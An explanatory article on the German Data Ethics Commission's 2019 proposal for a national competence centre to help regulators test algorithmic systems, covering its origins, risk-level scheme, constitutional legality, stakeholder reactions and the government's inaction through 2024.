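# Germany's proposed national competence centre for algorithmic systems

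## What problem was the competence centre meant to solve?

In October 2019 Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an expert body that the federal government had appointed the year before, recommended a national competence centre for algorithmic systems. The centre would be a federal pool of technical and legal expertise to help existing regulators check whether software complies with the law. The government did not build it. A year after the recommendation, the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv, 2020) could see no plans to do so. The centre was still only a proposal in October 2024, when *Die Einrichtung eines Kompetenzzentrums algorithmische Systeme im Rahmen der Umsetzung der KI-VO* (Roth-Isigkeit, 2024) examined its legality for vzbv. Germany's law implementing the European Union's AI Act, in force since July 2026, makes an existing regulator, the Federal Network Agency, the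 central authority for AI.

### The Data Ethics Commission

The governing parties promised the Commission in their coalition agreement, which is reproduced on the interior ministry's page, BMI's *Data Ethics Commission*. It was to take one year to give government and parliament a framework for data policy, algorithms and artificial intelligence. The government appointed 16 people on 18 July 2018, and they started work on 4 September, mostly behind closed doors. The interior and justice ministries ran the secretariat. An account in FIfF-Kommunikation (2020), a German computing journal, describes meetings of at least two days every month. It also describes how the disciplines used the same words for different things and had little time to sort this out before the one-year deadline.

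Christiane Wendehorst, a professor of civil law in Vienna, and Christiane Woopen, a medical ethicist in Cologne, were co-spokespersons for the 16 members. Klaus Müller, the head of vzbv, and Dieter Kempf, president of the Federation of German Industries (BDI), were both members. The federal data protection commissioner also had a seat, held first by Andrea Voßhoff and from January 2019 by Ulrich Kelber (BfDI, 2019). The other members included Marit Hansen, data protection commissioner of the state of Schleswig-Holstein; several computer scientists; and Mario Martini, a professor of administrative law in Speyer who had already written extensively about how the state might control algorithms.

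The Data Ethics Commission presented its final report, the Opinion, on 23 October 2019. It contains 75 recommendations (BfDI, *Report of the Data Ethics Commission strengthens Data Protection*, 2019). The first 35 concern data and the other 40 concern algorithmic systems (Hansen, *Die KI-Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission*, 2021). Recommendation 56 proposes the competence centre.

The Commission chose the term "algorithmic system" itself. The government had asked about AI and algorithmic decision-making as separate topics, but the Commission answered that AI is only one kind of algorithmic system and raises much the same legal and ethical questions as the others. A simple formula that sorts benefit claims can do as much damage as a neural network, so the Commission's proposals cover both.

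### Many regulators for one piece of software

German regulators mostly oversee a sector, such as finance or broadcasting, or a body of law, such as competition law, and none oversees software as such. Martini (2019) calls the result a patchwork in *Grundlinien eines Kontrollsystems für algorithmenbasierte Entscheidungsprozesse*, an opinion he wrote for vzbv while sitting on the Commission. His list includes the Federal Cartel Office, the state media authorities, the financial regulator BaFin, the stock exchange supervisors, the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency and the data protection authorities.

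A program that scores loan applicants processes personal data, so it falls under a data protection authority. If it marks down one ethnic group, it also raises a question of anti-discrimination law, and if a bank uses it, BaFin supervises the bank. Each of these bodies oversees only part of the program and lacks expertise the others have. On Martini's account, the data protection authorities have no particular competence in equal treatment law, while the Anti-Discrimination Agency has no deep knowledge of data protection. BaFin may have the broadest experience of inspecting algorithms, because it oversees automated securities trading, but its job there is to protect the trading system, not privacy. vzbv's *Algorithmenkontrolle* (2019), a position paper from the same spring, makes a similar point about online platforms, which answer to different authorities for different aspects of their business.

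Germany's federal structure also divides responsibility between the federation and the states (*Länder*). Under the constitution, the states normally carry out federal laws as well as their own, and the federation has only limited enforcement powers. In data protection, for example, a federal commissioner and the states' own authorities apply the same European regulation, the GDPR. The Commission criticised an "enforcement gap" in this system, above all against the largest companies, and said that the authorities needed far more staff and equipment. It also wanted them to coordinate more formally. If coordination failed, it thought the government should consider moving the supervision of private companies to a single federal authority and leaving the states to supervise public bodies.

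### The rules that regulators would have to apply

The Commission proposed giving these authorities much more to do. Its scheme starts by distinguishing three degrees to which a machine can take over a decision.

- In an *algorithm-based* decision, a person decides and relies at least partly on information that an algorithm has calculated.
- In an *algorithm-driven* decision, a person still decides, but the system's output narrows that person's real freedom to decide otherwise.
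- In an *algorithm-determined* decision, the system triggers the consequence automatically and no human decides the individual case.

The middle category matters most for regulators' workload. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing, so a company can argue that it does not apply once an employee signs off on the result. vzbv argued that in lending, the employee who signs off usually has no real power to depart from the score. The Commission agreed that such systems may affect people almost as strongly as fully automatic ones and wanted additional safeguards for them. Regulators would then have to check many programs that had largely escaped Article 22.

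How closely to check a system would depend on its potential for harm, which the Commission called criticality. This depends on how likely harm is and how severe it would be. Severity depends on the rights at stake, the number of people affected and the damage to society as a whole, which may exceed the sum of the individual losses. Likelihood depends, among other things, on the algorithm's role in the decision and on whether anyone can reverse the effects. The Commission sorted systems into five levels of criticality.

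| Level | Potential for harm | Measures proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | No special measures beyond the ordinary quality rules for products |
| 2 | Some | Duties such as labelling the system, publishing a risk assessment and disclosing information to regulators, who may check the system after its launch |
| 3 | Regular or significant | In addition, approval procedures before launch |
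| 4 | Serious | In addition, stronger duties of disclosure, which may extend to the factors used, their weights and the underlying data, and possibly a live interface for constant oversight |
| 5 | Untenable | A complete or partial ban |

Zweig and Krafft (2019) had already argued for grading oversight by risk in an opinion for vzbv that January. They argued that monitoring every decision-making system would take far more effort than it was worth and would hold back innovation, so the intensity of oversight should depend on the consequences for individuals and society. The Commission added a set of risk levels with specific duties at each level.

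The Commission's pyramid, however, sets no thresholds between its levels, so it is unclear where "some" potential for harm becomes "significant". The Commission left the legislator to develop a uniform, criteria-based test for all systems. Even with such a test, someone would have to apply it to an actual program, which requires a fair understanding of what the program does.

The Commission wanted the core rules set in European law, so it proposed a new EU regulation on algorithmic systems (EU-ASR). The regulation would contain general rules on the admissibility and design of systems, transparency, the rights of the people affected and supervisory structures. More specific EU and national rules would cover individual sectors. The regulation would also reach beyond data protection law, because a system can injure or discriminate against people without processing personal data. German regulators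 would have had to apply one set of concepts across every field and, in many fields, carry out a kind of inspection their staff had never done before.

### What an inspector would have to be able to do

The operator would write the published risk assessment, but a regulator would still have to judge whether the operator had measured the right things. The Commission wanted the assessment to cover the data and logic of the model, the quality and fairness of the data, and the model's accuracy, including its error rates for particular groups of people. An overall error rate of five per cent, for example, can coincide with a much higher rate in a small group, which an inspector would miss without knowing to ask for the breakdown.

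Inspecting records raises a similar problem. Operators of sensitive systems would have to log the program runs of software that may cause lasting harm, and describe their data sets and models in a form that supervisory staff can understand. They would have to state where the data came from, how they prepared them and what goal the model optimises. These descriptions would help inspectors, who would still need to know that a badly chosen goal can produce unlawful results from good data.

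Testing for discrimination takes more skill. The Algorithm Accountability Lab, a research group in Kaiserslautern, explained one standard method to the German parliament's inquiry commission on AI in January 2019. The tester treats the system as a black box, a function that turns several inputs into a result:

result = *f*(*x*, input 2, input 3, input 4)

The tester holds inputs 2 to 4 fixed, changes only *x*, and watches the result. If two loan applications differ only in the applicant's age and the system scores them differently, age caused the difference.

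Changing one field at a time can miss some discrimination. A lender's software may never receive an applicant's sex and still disadvantage women because it uses occupation or working hours, which correlate with sex. To detect this, the tester has to compare results across large numbers of real people and look for what lawyers call disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking rule falls harder on one group. Outsiders rarely have the data to do this. Martini gives the example of OpenSCHUFA, a campaign that collected credit records from volunteers to examine the scoring of the credit agency SCHUFA. The campaign was soon limited because the records were too few and not varied enough.

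vzbv therefore wanted the responsible authority to have access from the inside. Operators would maintain a technical interface through which the authority could run tests at any time. For systems that learn from data, the authority would also see the training data, the learning procedure, and the finished model with its inputs and outputs. Martini argued for real-time access because a learning system may have changed since the last inspection, so an authority must be able to examine the version in use that day. He also proposed control algorithms, programs that search a system's decisions for suspicious patterns and work out which factors weigh most heavily. A precedent existed in US financial markets, where a consolidated audit trail had monitored trading since November 2018.

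None of this is enough by itself to judge a system. Discussing whether to let private organisations use the interface, Martini warned that a test can disturb the system it examines or expose a company's trade secrets, and that an odd result may not reflect a real fault. Common standards for such tests did not yet exist. The Commission evidently saw the same difficulty, because it asked for support for technical and statistical quality standards for tests and audits.

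vzbv argued that nobody could assume existing authorities, such as state media authorities and consumer protection offices, had the expertise to do such work on their own. It gave no figures on staff or skills at that point in its paper, and Martini's remark about BaFin suggests that some authorities had more expertise than others. Still, the claim seems plausible, because the Commission's scheme called for statisticians and software engineers at a dozen or more authorities at once, and each would need them only for some of its cases.

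### Where the idea came from

Proposals for a central technical body were about three years old by then. Martini traces the idea of a "digital agency" to a December 2016 report by the Advisory Council for Consumer Affairs, which advises the justice ministry. vzbv (2017) then published theses demanding that humans be able to control algorithmic decision-making, but did not settle on an institution. *(Un)berechenbar*, an essay collection from Kompetenzzentrum Öffentliche IT, a research centre on public-sector computing, reprinted the theses with a footnote naming the main candidates in the debate: the regulators, a digital agency, or the TÜV, the private inspection bodies best known in Germany for testing cars.

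The German Informatics Society's page *Verbraucher-Scoring in der digitalen Welt* describes a 2018 study by a group of lawyers and computer scientists, commissioned by the Advisory Council. Martini cites the study as a source for the idea of an "agency for ADM systems" (ADM stands for algorithmic decision-making). According to DMEXCO's trade-press report *AI*, the group wanted mandatory testing and a digital agency that would both regulate and build up competence in government.

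Martini took a different view on whether the new body should itself regulate. In his opinion of 1 May 2019, which draws on his book *Blackbox Algorithmus* of the same year, he grants that a single authority for algorithms is appealing because it could gather scarce experts quickly, but he gives three reasons against it. First, such an authority would still need specialists in competition law, data protection and discrimination, because algorithms are used in all these fields. Second, the constitution leaves most enforcement to the states. Third, EU law guarantees the independence of the data protection authorities, so Germany could not simply take their work away from them.

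Martini's alternative was an *Unterstützungseinheit*, or support unit, a federal service body that would build up the technical knowledge to examine complex software. The specialised authorities would keep their powers. The unit would pass its findings to the authority in charge, which would decide what to do. It could also help turn legal requirements into technical standards and send expert test teams to assist in individual cases. His models were two federal institutions: the PTB (Germany's national institute for measurement) and the BSI (its office for information security).

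Martini also considered a private company, modelled on the institute that assesses the benefits of medicines for the German health system. A company might find it easier to recruit good people, but it would also handle other companies' trade secrets and take part in intrusive tests, which he thought would require heavy legal safeguards. He favoured a state body, and added that the state could give it tools for market and product surveillance, which would have made it closer to a regulator than a purely supporting body.

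vzbv published its position paper the next day and took over the narrower version. It quoted Martini's phrase about a technically skilled support unit, called the idea an appropriate solution, and asked the federal government to set one up while enforcement stayed with the sectoral authorities. It also asked the legislator to look for systems that no authority supervised at all, a gap that technical support alone could not close.

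Less than six months later, the Commission recommended much the same division of labour. It said that official powers should lie primarily with properly funded sectoral supervisory authorities, and that a national competence centre should assist them. Martini and vzbv's director Müller were both among the Commission's 16 members, so the earlier proposal very likely influenced the recommendation. This is an inference, because the Commission deliberated largely in private and the Opinion does not attribute recommendations to individual members.

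## What would the centre have done, and would it have been lawful?

The Opinion's summary describes the competence centre in a single sentence. In Recommendation 56, the Data Ethics Commission calls it a "repository of technical and regulatory expertise" that would help the sectoral supervisory authorities check whether algorithmic systems comply with the law. The description gives it no power to inspect a company, issue an order or impose a fine.

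Under Recommendation 55, those powers would stay mainly with the sectoral authorities, which already know their fields. The Commission also asked the government to expand and realign their remits, create new authorities where necessary, and fund and equip them all properly. In Recommendation 57 it called for quality standards for tests and audits, allowing for separate standards in critical fields. It also proposed, in Recommendation 62, advisory boards within the sectoral authorities so that official audits would take account of civil society and the companies affected.

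The Commission did not connect the last two proposals to the centre, so it is unclear whether the centre would have written the testing standards or only applied them. The centre would also have had no advisory board of its own. Wendehorst's slides on the EU's 2021 draft, *The Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*, describe the same division of labour and place the centre "at federal level".

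The summary does not specify the centre's legal form, location, budget or staff. It also leaves open whether authorities would have to consult the centre, whether the centre could demand data from companies, and who would pay for tests. The recommendation is compatible with a centre of ten people, which could write guidance and take on a few cases a year, or one of two hundred, which could test systems routinely.

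*Nationale KI-Aufsicht*, a study by Martini and Botta (2024) for the Bertelsmann Foundation, cites the full Opinion for the idea of a *Kontrollverbund*, a network of authorities that would jointly oversee critical algorithmic systems, and for the view that supervision should build on existing authorities. Both points concern supervision in general and do not determine what kind of body the centre would be.

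### How vzbv filled in the design

vzbv's *Handlungsempfehlungen der Datenethikkommission*, a list of tasks for the government drawn from the Opinion, repeated the recommendation in one sentence without adding to it. The detail came in June 2024, when Germany had to decide who would enforce the AI Act. vzbv's *AI-Act Verbraucher:innen bei der Umsetzung berücksichtigen* (2024) proposed placing the centre inside the central market surveillance authority that Germany had to name under the Act. The other market surveillance authorities could call on it when they needed to, and would remain responsible for their decisions.

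The AI Act lets market surveillance authorities investigate AI systems, for which they must gain access to the systems and analyse complex data. vzbv repeated its 2019 argument that expertise was missing, this time pointing to the many bodies that supervise high-risk AI in products already subject to EU safety law. It again gave no figures on their staff. But Martini and Botta count up to 80 authorities that share market surveillance in Germany. Most are state trade inspectorates that usually check the safety of technical equipment and consumer goods, so probably not all of them could test a machine-learning model.

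vzbv's version differs from the Commission's in two ways that matter for its legality. The Commission wanted technical and regulatory expertise, whereas vzbv now spoke only of technical and methodological expertise. vzbv also described the centre as helping authorities at state level, which Recommendation 56 does not mention in the summary. That is a natural reading, since so many of the authorities belong to the states, but it means that a federal body would take part in the states' work.

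The most concrete list of tasks is in the legal opinion that vzbv commissioned that autumn. As Roth-Isigkeit describes the plan, an authority could ask the centre for a statement, an expert opinion or a report on an individual case. The centre could also provide interfaces for analysing the data behind an AI system and run statistical tests, including tests for systematic discrimination.

### An illustration

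The following case and its figures are fictional. A state data protection authority receives complaints that a lender's scoring program treats women unfairly. Its lawyers can read the lender's documentation, but nobody on the staff has ever tested a statistical model. The authority asks the centre whether, among customers who repaid their loans on time, the program rates women as risky more often than men, and if so, why.

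The authority uses its own powers to obtain the lender's records, and the centre analyses 10,000 women and 10,000 men who repaid on time. The program had put 1,200 of the women and 700 of the men in its high-risk band, where interest rates are higher. In groups of this size, a gap of five percentage points is far too large to be due to chance. The centre then retrains the model several times, leaving out a different input each time. Without weekly working hours as an input, the high-risk band contains 800 of the women and still 700 of the men, and the model predicts defaults almost as well as before. The centre reports these results along with the method and its weak points, including that the records cover only people who were granted a loan.

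The lender replies that working hours are a legitimate sign of a customer's income. The authority has to decide whether that legally justifies the gap. It may accept the lender's reasons, order the lender to drop the input, or ask the centre to test a version that uses income directly. The authority's own officials sign the decision and defend it in court.

A centre with the regulatory expertise the Commission had in mind might also have advised data protection officials on how anti-discrimination law treats such a gap. They could well use that help, but it would bring the centre much closer to making the decision for them, so vzbv's narrower wording is easier to defend legally.

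### Is permanent help still administrative assistance?

Roth-Isigkeit delivered his six-page opinion on 7 October 2024. His client, vzbv, wanted the centre. He addressed doubts about whether the plan went beyond the rules on administrative assistance and whether it broke the ban on mixed administration. He concluded that the constitution allows the centre, but he attached conditions that would have restricted vzbv's plan.

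Article 35(1) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, obliges federal and state authorities to help one another, both within and across the two levels of government. This administrative assistance (*Amtshilfe*) is supplementary help that one authority gives another on request, and it can include technical examinations and expert statements. Roth-Isigkeit notes that, for this part of the analysis, it does not matter whether the centre helps a federal or a state body.

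The difficulty comes from section 4(2) of the Administrative Procedure Act, under which help does not count as administrative assistance if providing it is the helping authority's own task. A federal statistics office that lends a state regulator two analysts for one case is providing administrative assistance, but an office set up to lend analysts would not be, because lending them is its own task. Helping other authorities would be a main task of the centre, perhaps the decisive one, so Roth-Isigkeit thinks its work would probably fall outside administrative assistance.

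That does not make the centre unlawful. Article 35 creates a duty to help, and Roth-Isigkeit reads neither it nor the Administrative Procedure Act as forbidding other kinds of cooperation. The federation and the states may make their cooperation permanent as long as they respect the ban on mixed administration. He recommends that a statute name the centre, describe its task as providing technical expertise on request, and state clearly how far it may influence a decision.

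### The ban on mixed administration

Under this ban, the federation and the states must each carry out the tasks the constitution gives them on their own responsibility. The courts derive the ban from the rule of law and from democracy, which require that people can tell which government took a decision and hold it to account. An authority must therefore normally work with its own staff, equipment and organisation.

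Help that goes beyond administrative assistance is possible only for a special reason. Roth-Isigkeit says one such reason is that an authority depends on special skills or knowledge that only another authority can provide, and suggests that the methods for examining particularly complex AI systems could qualify. The lack of expertise that vzbv complained of would then also legally justify the centre.

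The authority in charge must keep what German lawyers call final responsibility (*Letztverantwortung*). It may draw on other people's knowledge but must direct the case itself. A federal body's advice may not bind a state authority, either legally or in practice. Roth-Isigkeit supports this with the Federal Constitutional Court's ruling on the Hartz IV joint agencies, in which the Federal Employment Agency and local governments together administered basic benefits for job seekers. By his account, the court found a breach of the principle because the federation had supplied an IT program whose design restricted the decisions local governments could take.

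That ruling seems especially relevant to a centre that would supply software. An interface that lets officials see the data and choose their own tests leaves the decision to them. A tool that returned only "compliant" or "non-compliant", using thresholds set by the centre, would be much more like the Hartz IV program. This comparison follows from Roth-Isigkeit's account of the ruling, though he does not make it himself.

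The ban's effect depends on whose AI an authority is checking. Martini and Botta conclude that an ordinary federal law could assign supervision of private providers to a single federal authority. The federation may legislate on economic matters, and Article 87(3) of the Basic Law allows it to create a federal authority, or use an existing one, for matters on which it may legislate. In 2019 Martini cited the states' role in enforcement as a reason against a single authority for all algorithms. But he and Botta recommended centralising supervision as far as possible for the AI Act, which works largely like product safety law.

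The rules differ for public bodies because the federation and each state supervise their own authorities, a power that Martini and Botta regard as a core element of statehood. An ordinary law therefore could not let a federal regulator take over supervision of a city office's chatbot or facial recognition. That would take a constitutional amendment or a treaty between the federation and the states, and even a treaty could not create a third level of government between them. A joint body could coordinate the authorities internally, though it would soon become slow, but it would breach the constitution if it made decisions that applied outside the administration.

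A support centre could avoid this dilemma, because it would leave every decision with the state authority. It would be most useful constitutionally in the supervision of state and local government, where the federation cannot simply take over. It would also have to be most careful about its influence there. Roth-Isigkeit wanted the same rules to apply when the centre helped another federal authority, since responsibility must be clear in those cases too.

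Martini and Botta argue that the AI Act requires national AI authorities to be completely independent, which would exclude ministerial supervision. If a ministry could instruct the centre, it might use the centre's advice to influence the independent authorities that receive it. vzbv's choice of location, the central market surveillance authority, would reduce this risk because that authority would itself have to be independent. Roth-Isigkeit did not discuss the independence of the authorities that the centre would advise.

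### Three conditions and an awkward requirement

Roth-Isigkeit found no decisive constitutional objection to the centre, but wanted the German law implementing the AI Act to set three conditions:

- Authorities may use the centre only for particularly complex cases.
- The centre acts only at the request of the responsible authority.
- The centre explains its recommendations well enough for officials to reach their own decision with their help.

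The first condition is stricter than vzbv's plan, under which authorities could call on the centre whenever they needed it. The second would prevent the centre from looking for problems on its own initiative. It could not have started the search vzbv asked for in 2019, for systems that no authority supervised, because there would be no responsible authority to request it. The third would require the centre to explain its findings. In the fictional case, the officials would need the figures, the method and its limits as well as the conclusion that "the program discriminates".

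This assumes that somebody at the authority can understand the explanation. If nobody can, Roth-Isigkeit argues, responsibility shifts to the centre in practice, and the authority merely carries out the centre's decision. He therefore says authorities must be able to decide simple cases alone, understand the centre's advice in complex ones and depart from it if necessary. This is a problem for vzbv's argument, because an authority with no technical expertise needs the centre most but, on this reading, could not lawfully rely on its advice.

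The requirement can still be met, because assessing a test takes less skill than running one. Judges rely on expert witnesses in a similar way. The official in the fictional case must be able to ask whether past borrowers resemble today's applicants and whether the lender's explanation fits the figures, but need not know how to retrain a credit model. A small authority might need only one or two people with statistical training for this. But even one at each of 80 authorities would mean 80 specialists, and Martini and Botta warn that qualified staff are already scarce.

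The centre therefore depends on Recommendation 55. If the government funded the centre by spending less on the authorities, their officials would be less able to question its advice, and the arrangement would be harder to defend in court. The AI Act also limits how much expertise the authorities can leave to others. Article 70(3) requires them to have enough staff who understand AI technology, data, fundamental rights, safety risks and the relevant law in depth. Martini and Botta take this to mean that staff must be able to examine both a health application and an algorithm that selects job applicants. For the early years, they suggest borrowing staff from other bodies, such as the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency.

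Roth-Isigkeit adds that the number of referrals could become relevant if authorities handed most of their cases to the centre. He gives no threshold, and one would be hard to set. An authority with three AI cases a year, all complex, might send all three to the centre and still decide each one itself. A better test might be how often authorities depart from the centre's advice, although a low rate could simply mean the advice was good.

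## Who supported the proposal, who objected, and what did the government do up to 2024?

Most people who commented on the Opinion in 2019 and 2020 argued about the five criticality levels or the proposed EU regulation. The few who mentioned the competence centre supported it, although Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, attached a condition.

### Who backed the centre

The most committed supporter was vzbv. When the Opinion came out, vzbv wrote one list of demands for the German government and another for EU legislators. The European list, *Recommendations of the Data Ethics Commission*, contains ten of the twelve German demands. It omits the demands for the centre and for better-equipped regulators, presumably because vzbv saw both as national matters.

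The first of three progress reports, vzbv's *Evaluierung* (2020), followed on 29 April 2020. It repeated vzbv's case from a year earlier for a technical support unit, but with a slightly different emphasis. In October 2019 vzbv had still asked for "technical and regulatory" expertise, in the Commission's words. By April 2020 it wanted the centre to help "above all" with methods and technology.

vzbv was hardly a neutral judge, since its director, Klaus Müller, had sat on the Commission. It was open about its membership, and argued that the Commission's balanced make-up gave the recommendations the standing of a broad social consensus. There is something to this. Tobias Keber, a professor of media law in Stuttgart, pointed out that a very mixed group had agreed on a joint report within a year, when dissenting opinions like those in a parliamentary inquiry of 2013 would have been conceivable.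 But agreement on a package of 75 recommendations says little about how much anyone other than vzbv cared about number 56.

Keber was one of five academics whose first reactions appear in the Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission*, a collection of expert comments for journalists. Two of the five mentioned the centre. Matthias Kettemann, who studied online rules at the Hans Bredow Institute in Hamburg, called such new institutions "important and right". He also worried that there were so many proposals that they would come to nothing unless politicians pursued them consistently.

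Anne Riechert, a professor of data protection law in Frankfurt, thought the centre could support the graded approach to risk. She listed it, along with quality seals, among measures that might strengthen citizens' trust in opaque systems. This is a more public role than the one in Recommendation 56, under which the centre would serve only regulators.

Keber did not mention the centre. Neither did Tobias Matzner, a professor of media and algorithms in Paderborn, though he thought the gap in enforcing existing law had received too little attention. Christian Grimme, an information systems researcher in Münster, did not mention it either, but he asked who would assess how very complex systems work, a question the centre was meant to answer and partly does. He also asked whether an inspector should examine the algorithm or the data when a system learns from data, and said that regulation would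 stay rather abstract until somebody settled such questions. vzbv had already said in 2019 that inspectors needed to see both the algorithm and the data.

### Bitkom's conditional yes

The most detailed reply came from industry. Bitkom's *Stellungnahme zum Gutachten und den Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* (2020), dated 2 April, is 46 pages long and goes through the recommendations one by one, with two sentences on the centre. Bitkom thought the idea "appears sensible" if the purpose was to build an understanding of how algorithmic systems work. It said this could lead to practical and appropriate regulation or, in some places, to no regulation.

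Bitkom supported a centre that would teach regulators about software, apparently hoping that better-informed regulators would regulate less. The Commission wanted a centre that would help regulators check compliance. One team could do both, but Bitkom did not say whether it would still support a centre that tested its members' products.

Bitkom responded similarly to Recommendation 55, which would strengthen the sectoral authorities. It welcomed more money, staff and technology if they produced a good understanding of the subject, and liked the plan to build on authorities that already know their sectors. But it objected that the Commission's scheme was so broad that it would cover activities no special regulator currently oversees, which would create a great deal of extra work. It also warned that several authorities might examine the same tool and reach different conclusions about its general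 design or transparency, leaving the manufacturer with contradictory demands.

The second problem is arguably a reason to have the centre. If a financial regulator and a data protection authority sent the same program to the same testers, they would start from the same measurements. Each would still have to reach its own decision, and those decisions might differ, but the two would be less likely to disagree about the facts. Bitkom did not make this connection. Supporting or opposing the centre was evidently not a priority for it, since the eight-page short version, Bitkom (2020), keeps the comments on supervision among its 20 main points but drops the centre.

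### The charge of over-regulation

Bitkom's overall judgement was much harsher than its comment on the centre. It accused the Commission of treating algorithms as risky in themselves and predicted over-regulation and bureaucracy that would help nobody. It wrote that trust would not grow if the Commission saw potential for harm even in the algorithm in a drinks machine.

The Commission has an easy reply about the drinks machine, because it placed the machine at level 1, and under Recommendation 39, which Bitkom reprints in full, systems at this level need no special control. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch understood it the same way and wrote in its summary, *Germany's data ethics commission releases 75 recommendations with EU-wide application in mind*, that drink dispensers "should not be regulated".

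Bitkom made a stronger version of this objection, arguing that if a drinks machine is the standard for harmlessness, everything more dangerous might need supervision. For instance, the Commission put online prices that follow supply and demand at level 2 because they might hide discrimination, even when every customer sees the same price. Level 2 brings duties such as a risk assessment, which Bitkom noted cost small firms relatively more than large ones. The Commission asked only for an "appropriate" assessment, but it left the thresholds vague, so a company could reasonably worry about which level its product would be assigned to. These objections don't count against the centre, which would have imposed no duties on companies and would have mattered just as much under a scheme with fewer or narrower levels.

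Bitkom raised an objection that applies more directly to the centre, writing that Germany should concentrate its limited capacity on developing algorithms, "not on controlling them". A testing centre would indeed recruit the same statisticians and engineers that companies want, leaving fewer for companies to hire. But the objection is hard to reconcile with Bitkom's answers on supervision, where it preferred stronger enforcement of existing rules to new ones. Enforcing existing rules against software also requires some of these specialists, and one shared team would cost less than a full team at each authority.

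Bitkom's comments also show why the need was likely to grow. It repeatedly asked who would judge whether a risk assessment was adequate, and who would define and check measures of fairness. It concluded that systems that keep learning after approval would need permanent testing by an authority. In Recommendations 55 and 56, the Commission said who would do the judging and checking, but it gave no comparable answer on who would define fairness.

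### Critics who addressed only the Opinion as a whole

The internet industry association eco (2019) warned on the day of publication that "regulatory fantasies" would slow down digitalisation. It objected mainly to a European regulation on algorithms and to compulsory interoperability between messaging services, and did not comment on the centre. It preferred public discussion and self-regulation, citing its own complaints office for illegal online content.

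Meyer (2019) collected further reactions for Fortune magazine in *A.I. Regulation Is Coming Soon. Here’s What the Future May Hold*. Eline Chivot of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank Meyer describes as a reliable defender of the technology industry, said that an EU law based on the Opinion would be a blueprint for failing in the digital economy. AlgorithmWatch welcomed some of the ideas but found parts "blurry". It expected trouble with the model for sorting systems by potential harm, since thousands already existed and several might fall between the categories. Neither comment addresses the expertise needed to enforce the proposed rules.

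Marit Hansen, a member of the Commission, gave Meyer the standard reply to the industry critics, which is that regulation helps companies by telling them which guarantees to demand from their suppliers. She named medicine and autonomous vehicles as fields that need such guarantees. The Commission had also tried to meet the objection in advance. DataEthics.eu's *German Data Ethics Commission Safeguarding Digital Sovereignty of Europe Is Ethical Responsibility* summarises the Commission's position as holding that ethical principles cannot replace regulation, but that not everything of ethical importance belongs in a law and regulation must not unduly hold back innovation.

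vzbv went further and argued that control would help the industry. Much of the public's mistrust, it said, comes from the fact that outsiders cannot tell whether these systems obey the law, so independent checks would make people more willing to use them. This is plausible, but vzbv offered no figures with the claim. An inspection that uncovers widespread discrimination might well reduce trust, at least for a while, and would still be worth having.

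### What the government did in 2020

On publication day, the federal data protection commissioner, Ulrich Kelber, another member of the Commission, said he hoped the government would adopt the Opinion's findings as guiding principles for its data policy. In April 2020, vzbv graded progress on ten recommendations, using a five-step scale from "not implemented" to "fully implemented".

Three of the ten received the lowest grade and the status "not begun": individual explanations for people affected by a decision, published risk assessments, and the centre. According to vzbv, the first two required EU legislation, which Germany could only press for in Brussels. But the federal government could have set up the centre alone. Six months is a short time to found a public body, but vzbv found no plan for one.

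In its AI strategy, first adopted in 2018, the government promised to consider setting up or expanding state bodies and private testing institutions to control algorithmic decisions. This was close to what the Commission later proposed, but vzbv knew of no initiative that had resulted from the promise.

The other was the labour ministry's AI observatory, the *Observatorium Künstliche Intelligenz in Arbeit und Gesellschaft*, which the government had created under the same strategy. vzbv did not count it because nothing in the observatory's description of its tasks indicated that it would support regulators directly. That seems the right criterion. Research on how AI changes work and society may be useful background for an inspector, but a data protection authority examining a suspicious credit-scoring program needs somebody to test it.

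In its second progress report, *Evaluierung* (2020), dated 12 October, vzbv again found no plan for the centre and again rejected the observatory as a substitute. The government had meanwhile responded to the European Commission's white paper on AI, a discussion paper that preceded the AI Act. It favoured a somewhat finer grading of risk than the white paper did. It also supported duties to document AI systems and keep records, but had no visible plans to help inspectors read those records.

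vzbv then placed its hopes in an update of the AI strategy, which the government had been expected to publish that summer. The update came in December 2020. vzbv's *Evaluierung* (2021) calls its plans for a regulatory framework too vague and well short of the Commission's recommendations. The strategy did stress the importance of an "appropriate control structure" and of being able to verify AI applications and their results, but vzbv still knew of no initiative for a centre.

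Parliament's own inquiry commission on AI divided its project groups by field, such as health, work and mobility. vzbv criticised the provisional results, arguing that rules written field by field would leave gaps in areas like finance and online retail. The final report appeared at the end of October 2020. A year later, vzbv said that many of the report's recommendations matched the Data Ethics Commission's, such as those on transparency for consumers and quality requirements. It did not cite the report in support of the centre, which suggests that the inquiry had not backed the idea.

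### Why nothing happened

vzbv quotes no government reason for not acting on the proposal in any of its three assessments of the centre. It suspected, in general terms, that business was putting strong pressure on ministers and the European Commission. Such pressure may explain their caution about labelling or published risk assessments, which Bitkom opposed or criticised. It explains less well why the centre was not created, since Bitkom had conditionally called the centre sensible and eco had not mentioned it.

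A likelier explanation is that the government was waiting for EU legislation. The Commission had designed the centre as part of a larger scheme that depended on a new EU regulation, and until that law existed, nobody could say exactly what the regulators would have to check. This is an inference, and it would only partly justify waiting, because data protection and anti-discrimination law already applied to algorithmic systems, and the Commission had complained that data protection law was weakly enforced as of 2019.

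### A second chance in the draft AI Act

The European Commission's draft AI Act, published in April 2021, gave vzbv a new argument. The 2020 white paper had proposed a European structure mainly to coordinate authorities, which vzbv thought would not help them inspect anything. The draft kept the coordination and, as vzbv described it in October 2021, also gave each member state a market surveillance authority that would carry out technical tests of high-risk AI systems when another responsible regulator asked. That regulator would take part in the tests.

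This is very close to the support unit that Martini proposed in 2019. vzbv therefore hoped the government would equip the new authority well enough for it to match the Commission's idea of a competence centre.

The hope depended on money and staff, because a right to request a test is of little use if the authority has nobody to run it. The draft also provided for tests of high-risk AI only, while the Data Ethics Commission had wanted help with algorithmic systems of every kind. The vzbv itself objected that the definition of high risk was too narrow and would miss many harmful systems. And a market surveillance authority would have to fit other regulators' requests around its own enforcement cases.

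### From 2021 to 2024

vzbv published its third progress report on 26 October 2021, a month after a federal election and a month before the Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats presented their coalition agreement. It is therefore a verdict on Angela Merkel's last government and not on the coalition that followed.

The new coalition had not built the centre by 2024 either, and it was still only a suggestion when vzbv renewed the proposal that year. Roth-Isigkeit was asked to address legal doubts about the centre but did not say who held them. Critics had spent five years criticising almost everything connected with the centre, but those doubts were the closest thing to an objection to the centre itself.

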